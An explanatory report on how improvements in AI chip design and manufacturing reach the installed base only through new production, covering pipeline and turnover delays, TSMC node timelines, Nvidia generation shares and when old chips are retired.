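# Why better chip technology reaches AI only through newly made chips: installed-base turnover and the hardware feedback loop

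## Why does a better chip design leave existing chips unchanged?

AI systems run on specialised computer chips in data centres that hold thousands of them. The combined computing power of those chips limits how large a system a company can train and how many copies of it can work at the same time. Chipmakers can raise the total by making more chips or better ones. But a new chip design or manufacturing process doesn't improve the chips already in service. It adds computing power only gradually, as factories make new chips, data centres install them, and the new chips come to supply more of the total than the old. By contrast, operators can copy a software improvement onto chips they already own.

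The delay has drawn attention because AI may eventually do much of the designing of chips. Better chips would then lead to better AI, which would design still better chips. The speed of that cycle would depend partly on how soon each round of improvements reached the machines that run the AI.

### Designs and process nodes

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the term "AI chip" in 2020 for a chip that gains speed and efficiency on AI calculations by giving up speed on others. AI programs mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers. These steps are predictable and largely independent of one another, so an AI chip can do huge numbers of them at once, while a general-purpose processor works mostly in sequence. An AI chip also uses less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors (the on-off switches that make up every digital chip) to multiply. The most widely used AI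 chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for video games, and most of those come from the American company Nvidia.

A chip's performance depends on its design and on the process used to make it. The design is the plan of the circuits, including how many calculating units the chip has, which number formats they accept and how memory supplies them with data. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as the 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The figure is only a label, and no part of the chip has to measure 3 nanometres. A newer node makes smaller transistors, which run faster and use less energy, and more of them fit on a chip.

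Design and manufacturing usually happen at different companies. Nvidia designs its GPUs and TSMC makes them. For Google's AI chip, the TPU, Google designs the architecture, Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, and TSMC manufactures the chip (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). An improvement can therefore start at any of these companies, but in each case TSMC has to make the chips that include it.

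Nvidia changed both the manufacturing process and the design when it moved from its Blackwell chips to their successor, Rubin. Rubin uses a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process and has 336 billion transistors, about 62% more than the late Blackwell model used for comparison in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), Rubin reaches 50 petaflops in Nvidia's most compact number format, compared with up to 10 for Blackwell. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. These are Nvidia's peak figures, and real work runs slower. The extra transistors can account for only part of the fivefold gain, and much of the rest must come from how the designers used them.

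Nvidia lists some of the changes in its July 2026 account of the architecture. The units that multiply tables of numbers take in twice as much data per clock cycle. A new type of memory, with a connection twice as wide, helps deliver data 2.8 times as fast. The circuits that compute exponentials, a step that had started to hold up the rest, run at up to four times Blackwell's rate.

### Why nobody can upgrade a finished chip

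All of those changes are physical. To make a chip, a factory uses a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the circuit. Light transfers each pattern onto a disc of silicon, and chemical steps then etch material away or deposit more of it. After dozens of layers, the transistors and the wires between them are fixed in place. The owner of a Blackwell chip therefore cannot widen its memory connection, add multiplying circuits or shrink its transistors.

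The manufacturer can't improve finished chips with a new design either. In August 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote in remarks quoted by Fierce Sensors that the company had changed the Blackwell mask to improve yield, the share of chips that come out working. Nvidia had shipped only samples by then and had not yet ramped up production, so nearly every Blackwell chip could benefit. If engineers had found the same improvement a year into production, the chips made during that year would not have benefited.

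Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are a partial exception. Unlike GPUs and TPUs, they have circuits that their owner can rearrange after manufacture, which is useful when the task is likely to change. However, MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* notes that FPGAs perform a given function less efficiently than chips customised for it. Rearranging the circuits also does not add transistors or make them smaller.

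A new design doesn't change how fast an old chip calculates, but it can lower what the chip is worth. If a newer chip does the same work for less electricity, the old one earns less, and its owner may switch it off sooner. CSET estimated that the costs and slowdowns of using older AI chips are at least ten times those of using state-of-the-art ones, largely because of the power the older chips draw.

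### Software, and how to compare it with hardware

Copying a program costs almost nothing, so when someone writes one that runs an AI model faster on a certain type of chip, every owner of that type can install it.

In April 2026 Nvidia reported that one of its Blackwell systems, running the language model DeepSeek-R1, produced about 2.7 times as much text per second as the same kind of system had six months earlier. Output per chip rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Engineers achieved this by rewriting the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip and by spreading users' requests more evenly across the chips. Three other comparisons in the same report showed smaller gains, of between 1.2 and 1.7 times.

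The Decoder compared the 2.7-fold gain with a 3.1-fold gain that Nvidia's rival AMD had achieved with a new chip architecture. Owners of the Nvidia system could get their gain by installing software, while AMD's customers had to buy new chips.

Hardware and software gains can be compared using effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the calculations, each physical calculation now counts as two effective ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research institute Epoch AI, uses this measure. In the model, software gains raise the effective compute of all existing hardware, while hardware gains apply only to new purchases. *GATE* cites studies that found the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy has halved roughly every 9 to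 16 months.

Economists call progress "embodied" when it takes effect only through newly built equipment. A more efficient jet engine, for example, saves fuel only on the aircraft that carry it. Progress is "disembodied" when it also raises the output of existing equipment, as better route planning does for an airline's whole fleet. Better chip technology is embodied progress, while better software is mostly disembodied, although some programs rely on circuits found only in the newest chips.

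### A fleet of 100 units

The installed base, or stock, is all the AI chips in service at a given time, measured by their combined computing power. New production, or the flow, is the computing power that newly made chips add in a given period. The turnover rate is a year's new production divided by the installed base. The retirement rate is the share of the installed base that leaves service each year.

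Analysts often measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would supply the same computing power, because one Rubin does the work of several older GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts each chip using its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database counts chips once they are ready for installation, even if no data centre has switched them on, and does not subtract retired ones, so its totals are somewhat higher than the true installed base.

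Suppose a fleet has 100 units of computing power and receives 20 more in new chips each year, a turnover rate of 20%. No chips are retired, and the factories keep making the same number of chips. Then one improvement arrives, either software that doubles efficiency or a design that doubles the power of each new chip and goes into production immediately.

| Effective units in the fleet | Before | On the day the improvement is ready | One year later |
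|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Software that doubles efficiency | 100 | 200 | 240 |
| Design that doubles power per chip | 100 | 100 | 140 |

Suppose a fleet of AI chips has 100 units of effective capacity and will receive another 20 units over the next year. Software that doubles the output of every chip immediately raises the existing fleet to 200 units, and it raises the new delivery to 40. A chip design that is twice as good also raises the delivery to 40 but leaves the existing fleet at 100. After a year, the new design alone gives a total capacity of 140 units instead of 120, an increase of about 17%. With both improvements the total would be 280, since the better software also runs on the better chips.

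The result depends heavily on the turnover rate. If the same fleet received 100 units a year instead of 20, after a year it would have 300 units with the new design, 50% more than the 200 it would have with the old one.

The example overstates how fast a new design spreads in one respect, because it assumes that the whole next delivery uses the new design. In practice, old and new designs sell side by side for a while. Rubin chips reach customers in a system called Vera Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the system brought in $20 billion in the quarter Nvidia reported in November 2026. Nvidia put its data-centre revenue for that quarter at $107.6 billion. The new system therefore made up less than a fifth of data-centre sales, though probably a larger share of the computing power sold, since it does more work for each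 dollar.

### Two delays

A chip improvement faces two delays. The pipeline delay is the time from a finished design or process improvement to the first chips running in a data centre. The turnover delay is the time from then until the new chips make up a large share of the installed base.

The pipeline delay and the turnover delay have different causes. The pipeline delay comes from manufacturing, testing, shipping and installing chips, and it exists even for a single rack. The turnover delay depends on how much computing power the new chips add each year compared with the stock they join. The table above includes no pipeline delay, yet the old chips still supply 100 of the 140 units a year later. A pipeline delay would postpone the first 40-unit delivery but leave the arithmetic after that date largely unchanged. A chipmaker could shorten the pipeline delay by getting its first chips out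 sooner, but that wouldn't shorten the turnover delay unless it also shipped more chips per year. New factories could shorten the turnover delay by raising the yearly volume, even if each chip still took as long to make.

### Three ways AI could speed its own progress

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce more capable AI that finds still better ones. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, and the better chips make it possible to train stronger systems or run more copies of them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. In the 100-unit fleet,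 the software loop multiplies the output of all the chips already installed, the chip-technology loop improves the chips in each delivery, and the chip-production loop increases the number delivered. The rest of this report examines how much the pipeline and turnover delays slow the chip-technology loop.

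## How long does a chip improvement take to reach a data centre?

A manufacturing change that raises the output of an existing factory can reach data centres in roughly half a year. A new chip design for an existing process takes about a year to reach them after the designers finish it. A new process node takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high-volume production. Nvidia's flagship AI chips have moved to recent nodes only two to four years after TSMC began volume production on those nodes.

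The pipeline delay starts when an improvement is ready, so it excludes the earlier research and design work. That work still lengthens each cycle of the chip-technology loop, and for a new node it takes up much of the cycle's total time.

### Developing a new process

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a node, building capacity for it and ramping up output now takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He gave the example of A14, the next full node after the current 2-nanometre one. TSMC expects A14 chips to run 10% to 15% faster for the same power, or to use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and to fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area.

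Researchers first develop new transistor structures, materials and machines. Engineers then qualify the process by showing that it makes working chips reliably enough to sell. They build test chips and measure how well the transistors perform and how many of the memory circuits work. By July 2026, both measures were close to 90% for TSMC's A14 process. TSMC plans to start risk production in 2027, making early chips for customers who accept that more of them may fail. It plans to start volume production in 2028, about two years after the process mostly worked on test chips.

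A new manufacturing tool can also take years to enter production. The equipment maker ASML already sells High-NA EUV machines, which print finer patterns than the machines now in general use. According to *台积电法说会*, 张's report on TSMC's October 2026 call, the company plans to adopt them only in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

### Designing the chip

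Chip designers start work before the manufacturing process is ready. In July 2026, TSMC's customers were already sending in A14 designs, ahead of schedule and before risk production began. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance.

A company must also choose its manufacturer and node during the design phase, because the ready-made circuit blocks that designers rely on are specific to both. Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff make this point in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, a 2023 paper that models how long chips take to reach the market.

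Engineers first describe the chip's circuits in code and run simulations to check that they work, a step called verification. Software then translates the code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. The engineers check this layout against the factory's rules, and a single violation can force them to redo part of it. Once everything passes, they send the final design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

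Layout and checking become much harder on finer nodes, but engineers have to lay out each distinct block only once, no matter how often it appears on the chip. For Apple's A11 phone processor, Ning and colleagues estimated that about 514 million of the 4.3 billion transistors needed this work. An AI chip benefits from the same shortcut because it repeats the same calculating unit many times.

The length of the earlier design work is hard to estimate. Ning and colleagues found no simple link between a chip's architecture and its design time, and they left users of the model to supply the figure. In January, Wei estimated that customers need two to three years to prepare to make full use of an advanced process, and another one to two years to ramp up a product once they have approved it.

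The time between product launches is a poor measure of how long a chip improvement takes to reach a data centre. Nvidia began shipping the H100 by October 2022 and Blackwell in late 2024, about two years apart. But a company with several design teams can launch a chip every two years even if each chip takes four years to develop.

### From tape-out to a finished package

After tape-out, the factory makes the masks and begins processing wafers, the silicon discs that each hold many chips. Ning and colleagues estimate that a batch of about 25 wafers takes 12 to 20 weeks to process, with the 5-nanometre node taking the longest. Testing and packaging take another six weeks in their model. They took these numbers from published reports because manufacturers keep their actual figures secret. The newest nodes may well take longer, because processing time in the model rises as transistors shrink.

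On these figures, the first samples of a 5-nanometre chip arrive about six months after tape-out. Engineers then look for faults that the simulations missed. If a correction changes the lowest layers of the chip, new wafers have to go through the whole process, which can add as much as six months more. A change to the upper wiring takes less time if the factory has kept half-finished wafers in reserve.

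The time to make a large order also depends on the factory's capacity:

production time = (wafers ordered ÷ wafers finished per week) + processing time for one batch

Adding factory capacity delivers most of a large order sooner, but not the first wafers. Suppose a company orders 100,000 wafers from a factory that finishes 5,000 a week and needs 20 weeks to process each batch. The first wafers come out after 20 weeks and the last after 40. If the factory doubled its equipment, the last wafers would come out after 30 weeks, but the first would still take 20. If other customers' wafers are ahead in the queue, the whole order comes out later.

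An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Memory companies make these stacks at the same time as TSMC makes the processor. But packaging can't begin until every part has arrived, so a shortage of memory can hold up finished processors.

The six weeks for packaging also exclude any wait for a free production line. In July 2026, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed competing suppliers.

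### Installation and power

Server makers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build them into racks. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, along with the cables and switches that connect them. Data-centre staff then install the racks, connect power and cooling, and test the system.

Installation can be quick if the building is ready. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started training on its Colossus system 19 days after the first rack arrived. The companies had built the whole facility in 122 days. Nvidia said systems of that size usually take many months to years.

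Developers can prepare the site while the chips are still in production. Cloud companies told Wei that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier. In July Wei said that TSMC checks the progress of customers' buildings and racks so that its chips don't end up in inventory. At the start of 2026 Wei thought wafer supply, not electricity, was the bottleneck. If electricity becomes the bottleneck, finished chips could wait for months in a warehouse, and the pipeline delay would grow even if nothing changed in the factories.

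### Three kinds of improvement

A change to an existing process, a new design and a new node enter this sequence at different points.

| Improvement | Starting point | Stages still to come | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that raises yield or output in an existing factory | The factory adopts it | Wafer processing, packaging, installation | 5 to 7 months |
| New design on an existing node | Tape-out | Samples, corrections, production, packaging, installation | About a year |
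| New node | Development begins | Every stage, including new factory capacity | 5 to 7 years to reach high volume |

A change to the manufacturing process can spread quickly because nobody has to redesign the chip. Wafers started after the change come out 12 to 20 weeks later, and packaging adds another six weeks. A change near the end of the process takes effect sooner because wafers already in the factory also pass through the improved step.

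The gains are often small. In January, Wei mentioned productivity improvements of 1% or 2% from TSMC's use of AI in its factories. But the gains apply to every chip the improved production lines make, and TSMC is relying on productivity for extra output in 2026 and 2027 while it builds new factories.

Some process changes require work from customers. TSMC plans a version of A14, called A13, that shrinks the layout's dimensions by 3%, saving about 6% of the area. Designs for A14 will carry over, but A13 will enter volume production in 2029, a year after A14.

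The one-year estimate for a new design allows six months for samples and six for the first production chips, and a serious error would add months. A company can save time by starting production before it finishes testing the samples, but it risks having to scrap the wafers.

### Blackwell, from announcement to most of the new computing power

Nvidia's Blackwell was a new design on a largely existing process, an improved version of the 5-nanometre family that Nvidia had used for the H100. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. By August customers had samples, and Nvidia had already changed the mask to raise the yield. If those samples spent about six months in manufacturing, Nvidia must have sent the original design to TSMC by February 2024.

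Commercial shipments of Blackwell began in late 2024. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the following quarter, it made up nearly 70% of revenue from computing products.

Blackwell's share of the new computing power was higher, because it supplies more computing power per dollar. By Epoch AI's price estimates, a Blackwell chip costs roughly 30% to 45% more than an H100. It supplies about 2.5 times as much computing power in 8-bit calculations, or around 1.8 times as much per dollar. On this rough calculation, Blackwell supplied close to half of the computing power that Nvidia sold in the quarter to January 2025 and about four-fifths in the quarter to April.

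Blackwell supplied most of Nvidia's new computing power about a year after its announcement, in its second quarter of large-scale shipments. This is based on sales figures, so some of the chips will have started running in data centres a little later.

Sales of the older H100 and the closely related H200 rose again in the quarter after April 2025, even though Nvidia had described the transition to its newer Blackwell chips as nearly complete.

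Blackwell Ultra, a smaller redesign with more memory, spread faster. Nvidia began shipping it in mid-2025, and within about two quarters it made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

Shilov's figure of $20 billion for Rubin covers its debut quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is nearly twice what Blackwell brought in during the quarter to January 2025, but it was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, compared with a third for Blackwell, because that revenue had roughly tripled in between. As total sales grow, a new generation has to ship in ever larger amounts to reach the same share.

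### How long AI chips take to move to a new node

Phones usually get a new node first. Nvidia's flagship AI chips have followed after a gap that has grown over the last three nodes.

| TSMC node | Start of volume production | First Nvidia flagship AI chip | First shipments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre | Spring 2018 | A100 | June 2020 | Just over 2 years |
| 5-nanometre | Spring 2020 | H100 | By October 2022 | About 2½ years |
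| 3-nanometre | Late 2022 | Rubin | Debut quarter August to October 2026 | More than 3½ years |

The gap for the 3-nanometre node is long partly because Nvidia skipped the node for Blackwell and improved the chip's design instead. AMD used it before Nvidia did, launching AI chips with 3-nanometre parts in mid-2025.

The table also makes the gaps look somewhat longer than they were, because TSMC keeps releasing improved versions of each node. It began volume production of its first 2-nanometre process, N2, in late 2025 and scheduled an improved version, N2P, for the second half of 2026. A chip that uses a later version could not have launched before that version was in production.

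The gap could shrink again. In its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC reported strong demand for N2 and interest in A14 from both smartphone and AI customers. It has said less about how many of those AI customers want N2 for the main calculating chips rather than for other data-centre processors.

### Yield learning and the production ramp

Large chips have a particular reason to wait for a node to mature. A new process leaves more tiny defects on each wafer, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. Ning and colleagues use a standard formula for the share of chips that work:

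yield = (1 + A × D ÷ 3)<sup>−3</sup>

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and the 3s reflect how strongly defects cluster. The table below applies the formula to a phone processor the size of Apple's A11 and to an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100. The two defect rates are illustrative.

| Defects per square centimetre | Phone chip (0.88 cm²) | AI chip (8 cm²) |
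|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% work | 17% work |
| 0.1 | 92% work | 49% work |

Cutting the defects by two-thirds gives the phone company about 18% more working chips from each wafer, and the AI company nearly three times as many as before. In practice the difference is smaller, because makers of large chips include spare calculating units, switch off the faulty ones and sell the rest of the chip. Even so, a company with a large chip design gains much more from a year or two of other customers' production than a company with a small one.

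Engineers raise the yield by examining failed chips, tracing the faults to a machine or a step, and adjusting it. They can test some changes on partly processed wafers, but a complete run takes 12 to 20 weeks, so only about three or four fit in a year if each depends on the results of the last. Factories speed this up by trying many changes side by side.

Output rises as the yield improves and the manufacturer brings more equipment into use. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the yield was already good. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that the node supplied 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC expects the node's yearly output to double in 2027. The 3-nanometre node, launched almost four years earlier, supplied 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 24% in 2025 as a whole.

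TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, has warned against reading too much into a new node's percentage of revenue. The company's total revenue is now much larger than when earlier nodes started, so a small share can be a lot of wafers. Still, a node can keep growing for years, as 3-nanometre has. An analyst on the January call noted that revenue from a TSMC node used to peak in its second or third year, and now stays high in its fourth or fifth. Wei attributed this to successive waves of customers joining. Rubin fits that pattern, arriving nearly four years after the 3-nanometre launch.

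### Why a new factory adds years

An improvement can reach its first customers through existing factories, but a manufacturer may have to build new factories to make many more chips. Wei said in April 2026 that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". Ning and colleagues cite three to four years before production begins.

After a chip factory is built, its machines still have to be installed. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and planned to install the machines during the year. It has since brought the start of volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027. Even on this faster schedule, volume production will start more than a year and a half after the building was finished.

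Spending on factories takes years to increase the supply of chips. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected this to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the main increase in 2028 and 2029. By July the company had raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

Part of the expansion is for the 3-nanometre node, which is four years old. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, but it made an exception because of demand from AI. In April it listed three new 3-nanometre factories: one in Taiwan due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, the second Arizona factory, and one in Japan due in 2028. In October it added another in Taiwan, due in the first half of 2028.

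TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. This avoids the wait for a new building but leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre chips, which are also in demand.

The long construction times also mean that a factory may start out making a different generation of chips from the one on sale when the company decided to build it. If Nvidia keeps introducing a new generation about every two years, Rubin's successor will arrive around the time that most of the capacity TSMC is paying for in 2026 comes into use.

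## How new are the AI chips in service, and how long are they kept?

About two-thirds of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 came from chips less than a year old. Owners usually keep a chip for several years, but sales have grown so fast that older chips supply a minority of the total. A new generation therefore mainly has to outweigh the chips sold in the previous year or two.

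### How to count the world's AI chips

Most AI chip companies don't publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales using the revenue it reports each quarter from computing products. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, based on managers' remarks on earnings calls, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For example, Blackwell's $11 billion in revenue in the quarter to January 2025 comes to about 300,000 chips at $37,000 each, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 per chip.

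The researchers have less data on other companies' chips. For Google's TPUs, they estimate what Google pays Broadcom and divide it by a modelled price per chip. For Amazon's Trainium chips, they combine a sales figure that Amazon disclosed with what they know about its large data centres. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts. The count leaves out several smaller makers, such as Cerebras, and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

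Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one check on the revenue method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The method gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's figures are right, it undercounts by nearly a million H100-equivalents, which is less than a tenth of Nvidia's total. Estimates for one chip model in one quarter are less certain, and the top of Epoch AI's 90% range is usually about twice the bottom.

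### Size and growth of the stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gave a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, and their servers and buildings would need more. The total included Nvidia's sales only up to late October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gave a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

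The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than all the AI chips in the database for 2022 and 2023 combined.

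Growth in AI computing power has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it put growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Both estimates are based on the computing power sold each quarter rather than the installed base, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base eventually grows at the same rate. There are signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

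The growth comes from both higher spending and better chips. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Together, these imply growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the latest estimate. On this rough split, better chips account for a little under half of the growth.

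Performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were still choosing H100s. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell.

### How old the stock is

The table below adds up Epoch AI's estimates for each year up to 2024 and assigns the rest of the 20 million to 2025.

| Year of sale | H100-equivalents | Share of the total at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
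| 2022 and 2023 | 1.6 million | 8% |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 27% |
| 2025 | 13 million | 65% |

The table leaves out chips sold before 2022, but those would add only about 300,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia. The stock tripled in 2025, a rate at which it doubles in about seven and a half months, so half of the computing power at the end of that year had been added within that time.

In 2025, chipmakers added 13 million H100-equivalents to a stock of about 7 million. That is a turnover rate of about 190%, compared with only 20% in the first section's example. Growth of 2.6-fold a year corresponds to a rate of 160%, which is lower than in 2025 but still very high.

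H100-equivalents may also make the stock look older than it is for some kinds of work, because they measure only how fast a chip can calculate. An AI agent's speed on a long task also depends on the chip's memory and on the connections between chips, which have improved faster. Epoch AI found that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chips less than a year old supply about 78% of the capacity for such work, compared with about 62% of plain computing power.

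### Chips sold and chips switched on

Some of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If chips take three months to go from sale to service, about 16 million were in service, the amount sold by the end of September, and if they take six months, about 12 million were. Between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI computing power sold by then may have been in transit, in storage or in half-finished data centres.

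A delay of three months seems more likely than six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. However, Nvidia often sells to server builders, and it can record the sale before a cloud company receives the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of six weeks to six months, with a middle estimate of three months.

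A few months' delay matters much more in this industry than in one that grows slowly. A three-month delay would leave less than 1% of the equipment idle if the stock grew by 3% a year, but it leaves about a fifth idle when the stock triples every year, as it does here. The idle chips are all new, so the working stock contains a smaller share of the latest generation than one would estimate from sales figures.

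### From Volta to Blackwell

Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Since 2017 the company has replaced its main data-centre chip three times, going from Volta (the V100) to Ampere (the A100), then Hopper, then Blackwell. The table shows each generation's share of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. The first five rows come from an early 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, and the last two are sums of the later sales estimates.

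| End of | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | – | – |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | – | – |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | – | – |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | – |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | – |
| 2024 (sales) | – | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| October 2025 (sales) | – | 3% | 41% | 56% |

The two rows for 2024 differ mostly in Ampere's share. The chip mix in the earlier estimate comes from a list of known clusters that covers only about 20% of the total. That estimate also allows three months for installation, so it does not include Blackwell. The sales estimates begin in 2022, so they miss the A100s that Nvidia sold before then. Ampere's true share at the end of 2024 was probably between 7% and 21%.

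Ampere and Hopper each took five quarters from their first appearance in these figures to exceed half of Nvidia's computing power. Blackwell took three, from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Hopper also fell below half sooner, about three years after its introduction, compared with about four for Volta and Ampere.

Hopper's share fell quickly because customers nearly stopped buying it, while most of the Hopper chips from earlier years are still running. Customers spent about $23 billion on H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent only $0.6 billion on them and $47.5 billion on Blackwell.

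A count of publicly known clusters suggests a much older stock. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled by an investment firm, lists about 461,000 Hopper chips and only about 120,000 Blackwell chips in service at the start of July 2026, with another 309,000 Blackwells being installed and 1.66 million announced. It concludes that Hopper makes up the installed base and that Blackwell has "only just begun to land".

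The sales figures are probably more accurate than the count. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Eight months later, the count included only about 4% of that number, compared with about 11% of the Hoppers. Installation delays can explain some of the missing Blackwells, but hardly all of them. Private companies own most of the new clusters and publish little about them, so such a count tends to miss new chips more often than old ones.

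### The leading developers have newer chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing capacity faster than the rest of the world, so their chips are newer on average. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into computing power by assuming that OpenAI's new chips in each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. On that assumption, OpenAI went from 384,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the later figure. Anthropic went from about 209,000 to more than a million. The Anthropic estimate is less certain, partly because it relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors.

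Each company therefore added nearly four-fifths or more of its computing power within the year, compared with about two-thirds for the world. A new chip generation can make up most of a leading developer's fleet sooner than it makes up most of the world's stock.

A developer can also grow by taking over chips already in service. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It also rented part of the newer Colossus 2. Together they cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 runs mostly on Hopper chips, so the deal made Anthropic's fleet larger and somewhat older without adding to the world's total stock of chips.

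The developers' fleets can't grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and kept growing by a third each year, it would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their fleets could grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

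### When does it pay to switch off an old chip?

A chip can lose value in its owner's accounts, lose resale value, or leave service, often at different times. Only leaving service reduces the computing power available for AI. A chip written down to zero in the accounts still runs as fast as it did when it was new.

An owner who has already paid for a chip can ignore the purchase price when deciding whether to keep it. Running it is worthwhile as long as

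hourly earnings > electricity + space + upkeep

An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and other computer equipment. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 12 cents an hour. Customers who rented H100s for a year paid about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024, so electricity cost around 5% of the rental price. Cooling, space and repairs add to the owner's costs, but the rental price would still have to fall very far before switching the chip off saved money.

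Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and suggested that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. When computing power is scarce, customers rent old chips too, so owners have more reason to keep them.

### Sites with no spare power

The calculation changes if a data centre is already using all the electricity available to it, because each old chip then takes up power that a better chip could use. The table uses the power figures in Epoch AI's documentation, which include each chip's share of the power used by other computer equipment but exclude cooling.

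| Chip | Power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents at a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 930 W | 0.32 | 34,000 |
| H100 | About 1,450 W | 1 | 69,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | About 2,090 W | 2.53 | 121,000 |

An owner who replaces every H100 at a full site with Blackwells gets about 76% more computing power from the same electricity. Replacing A100s gives more than three and a half times the computing power the A100s provided.

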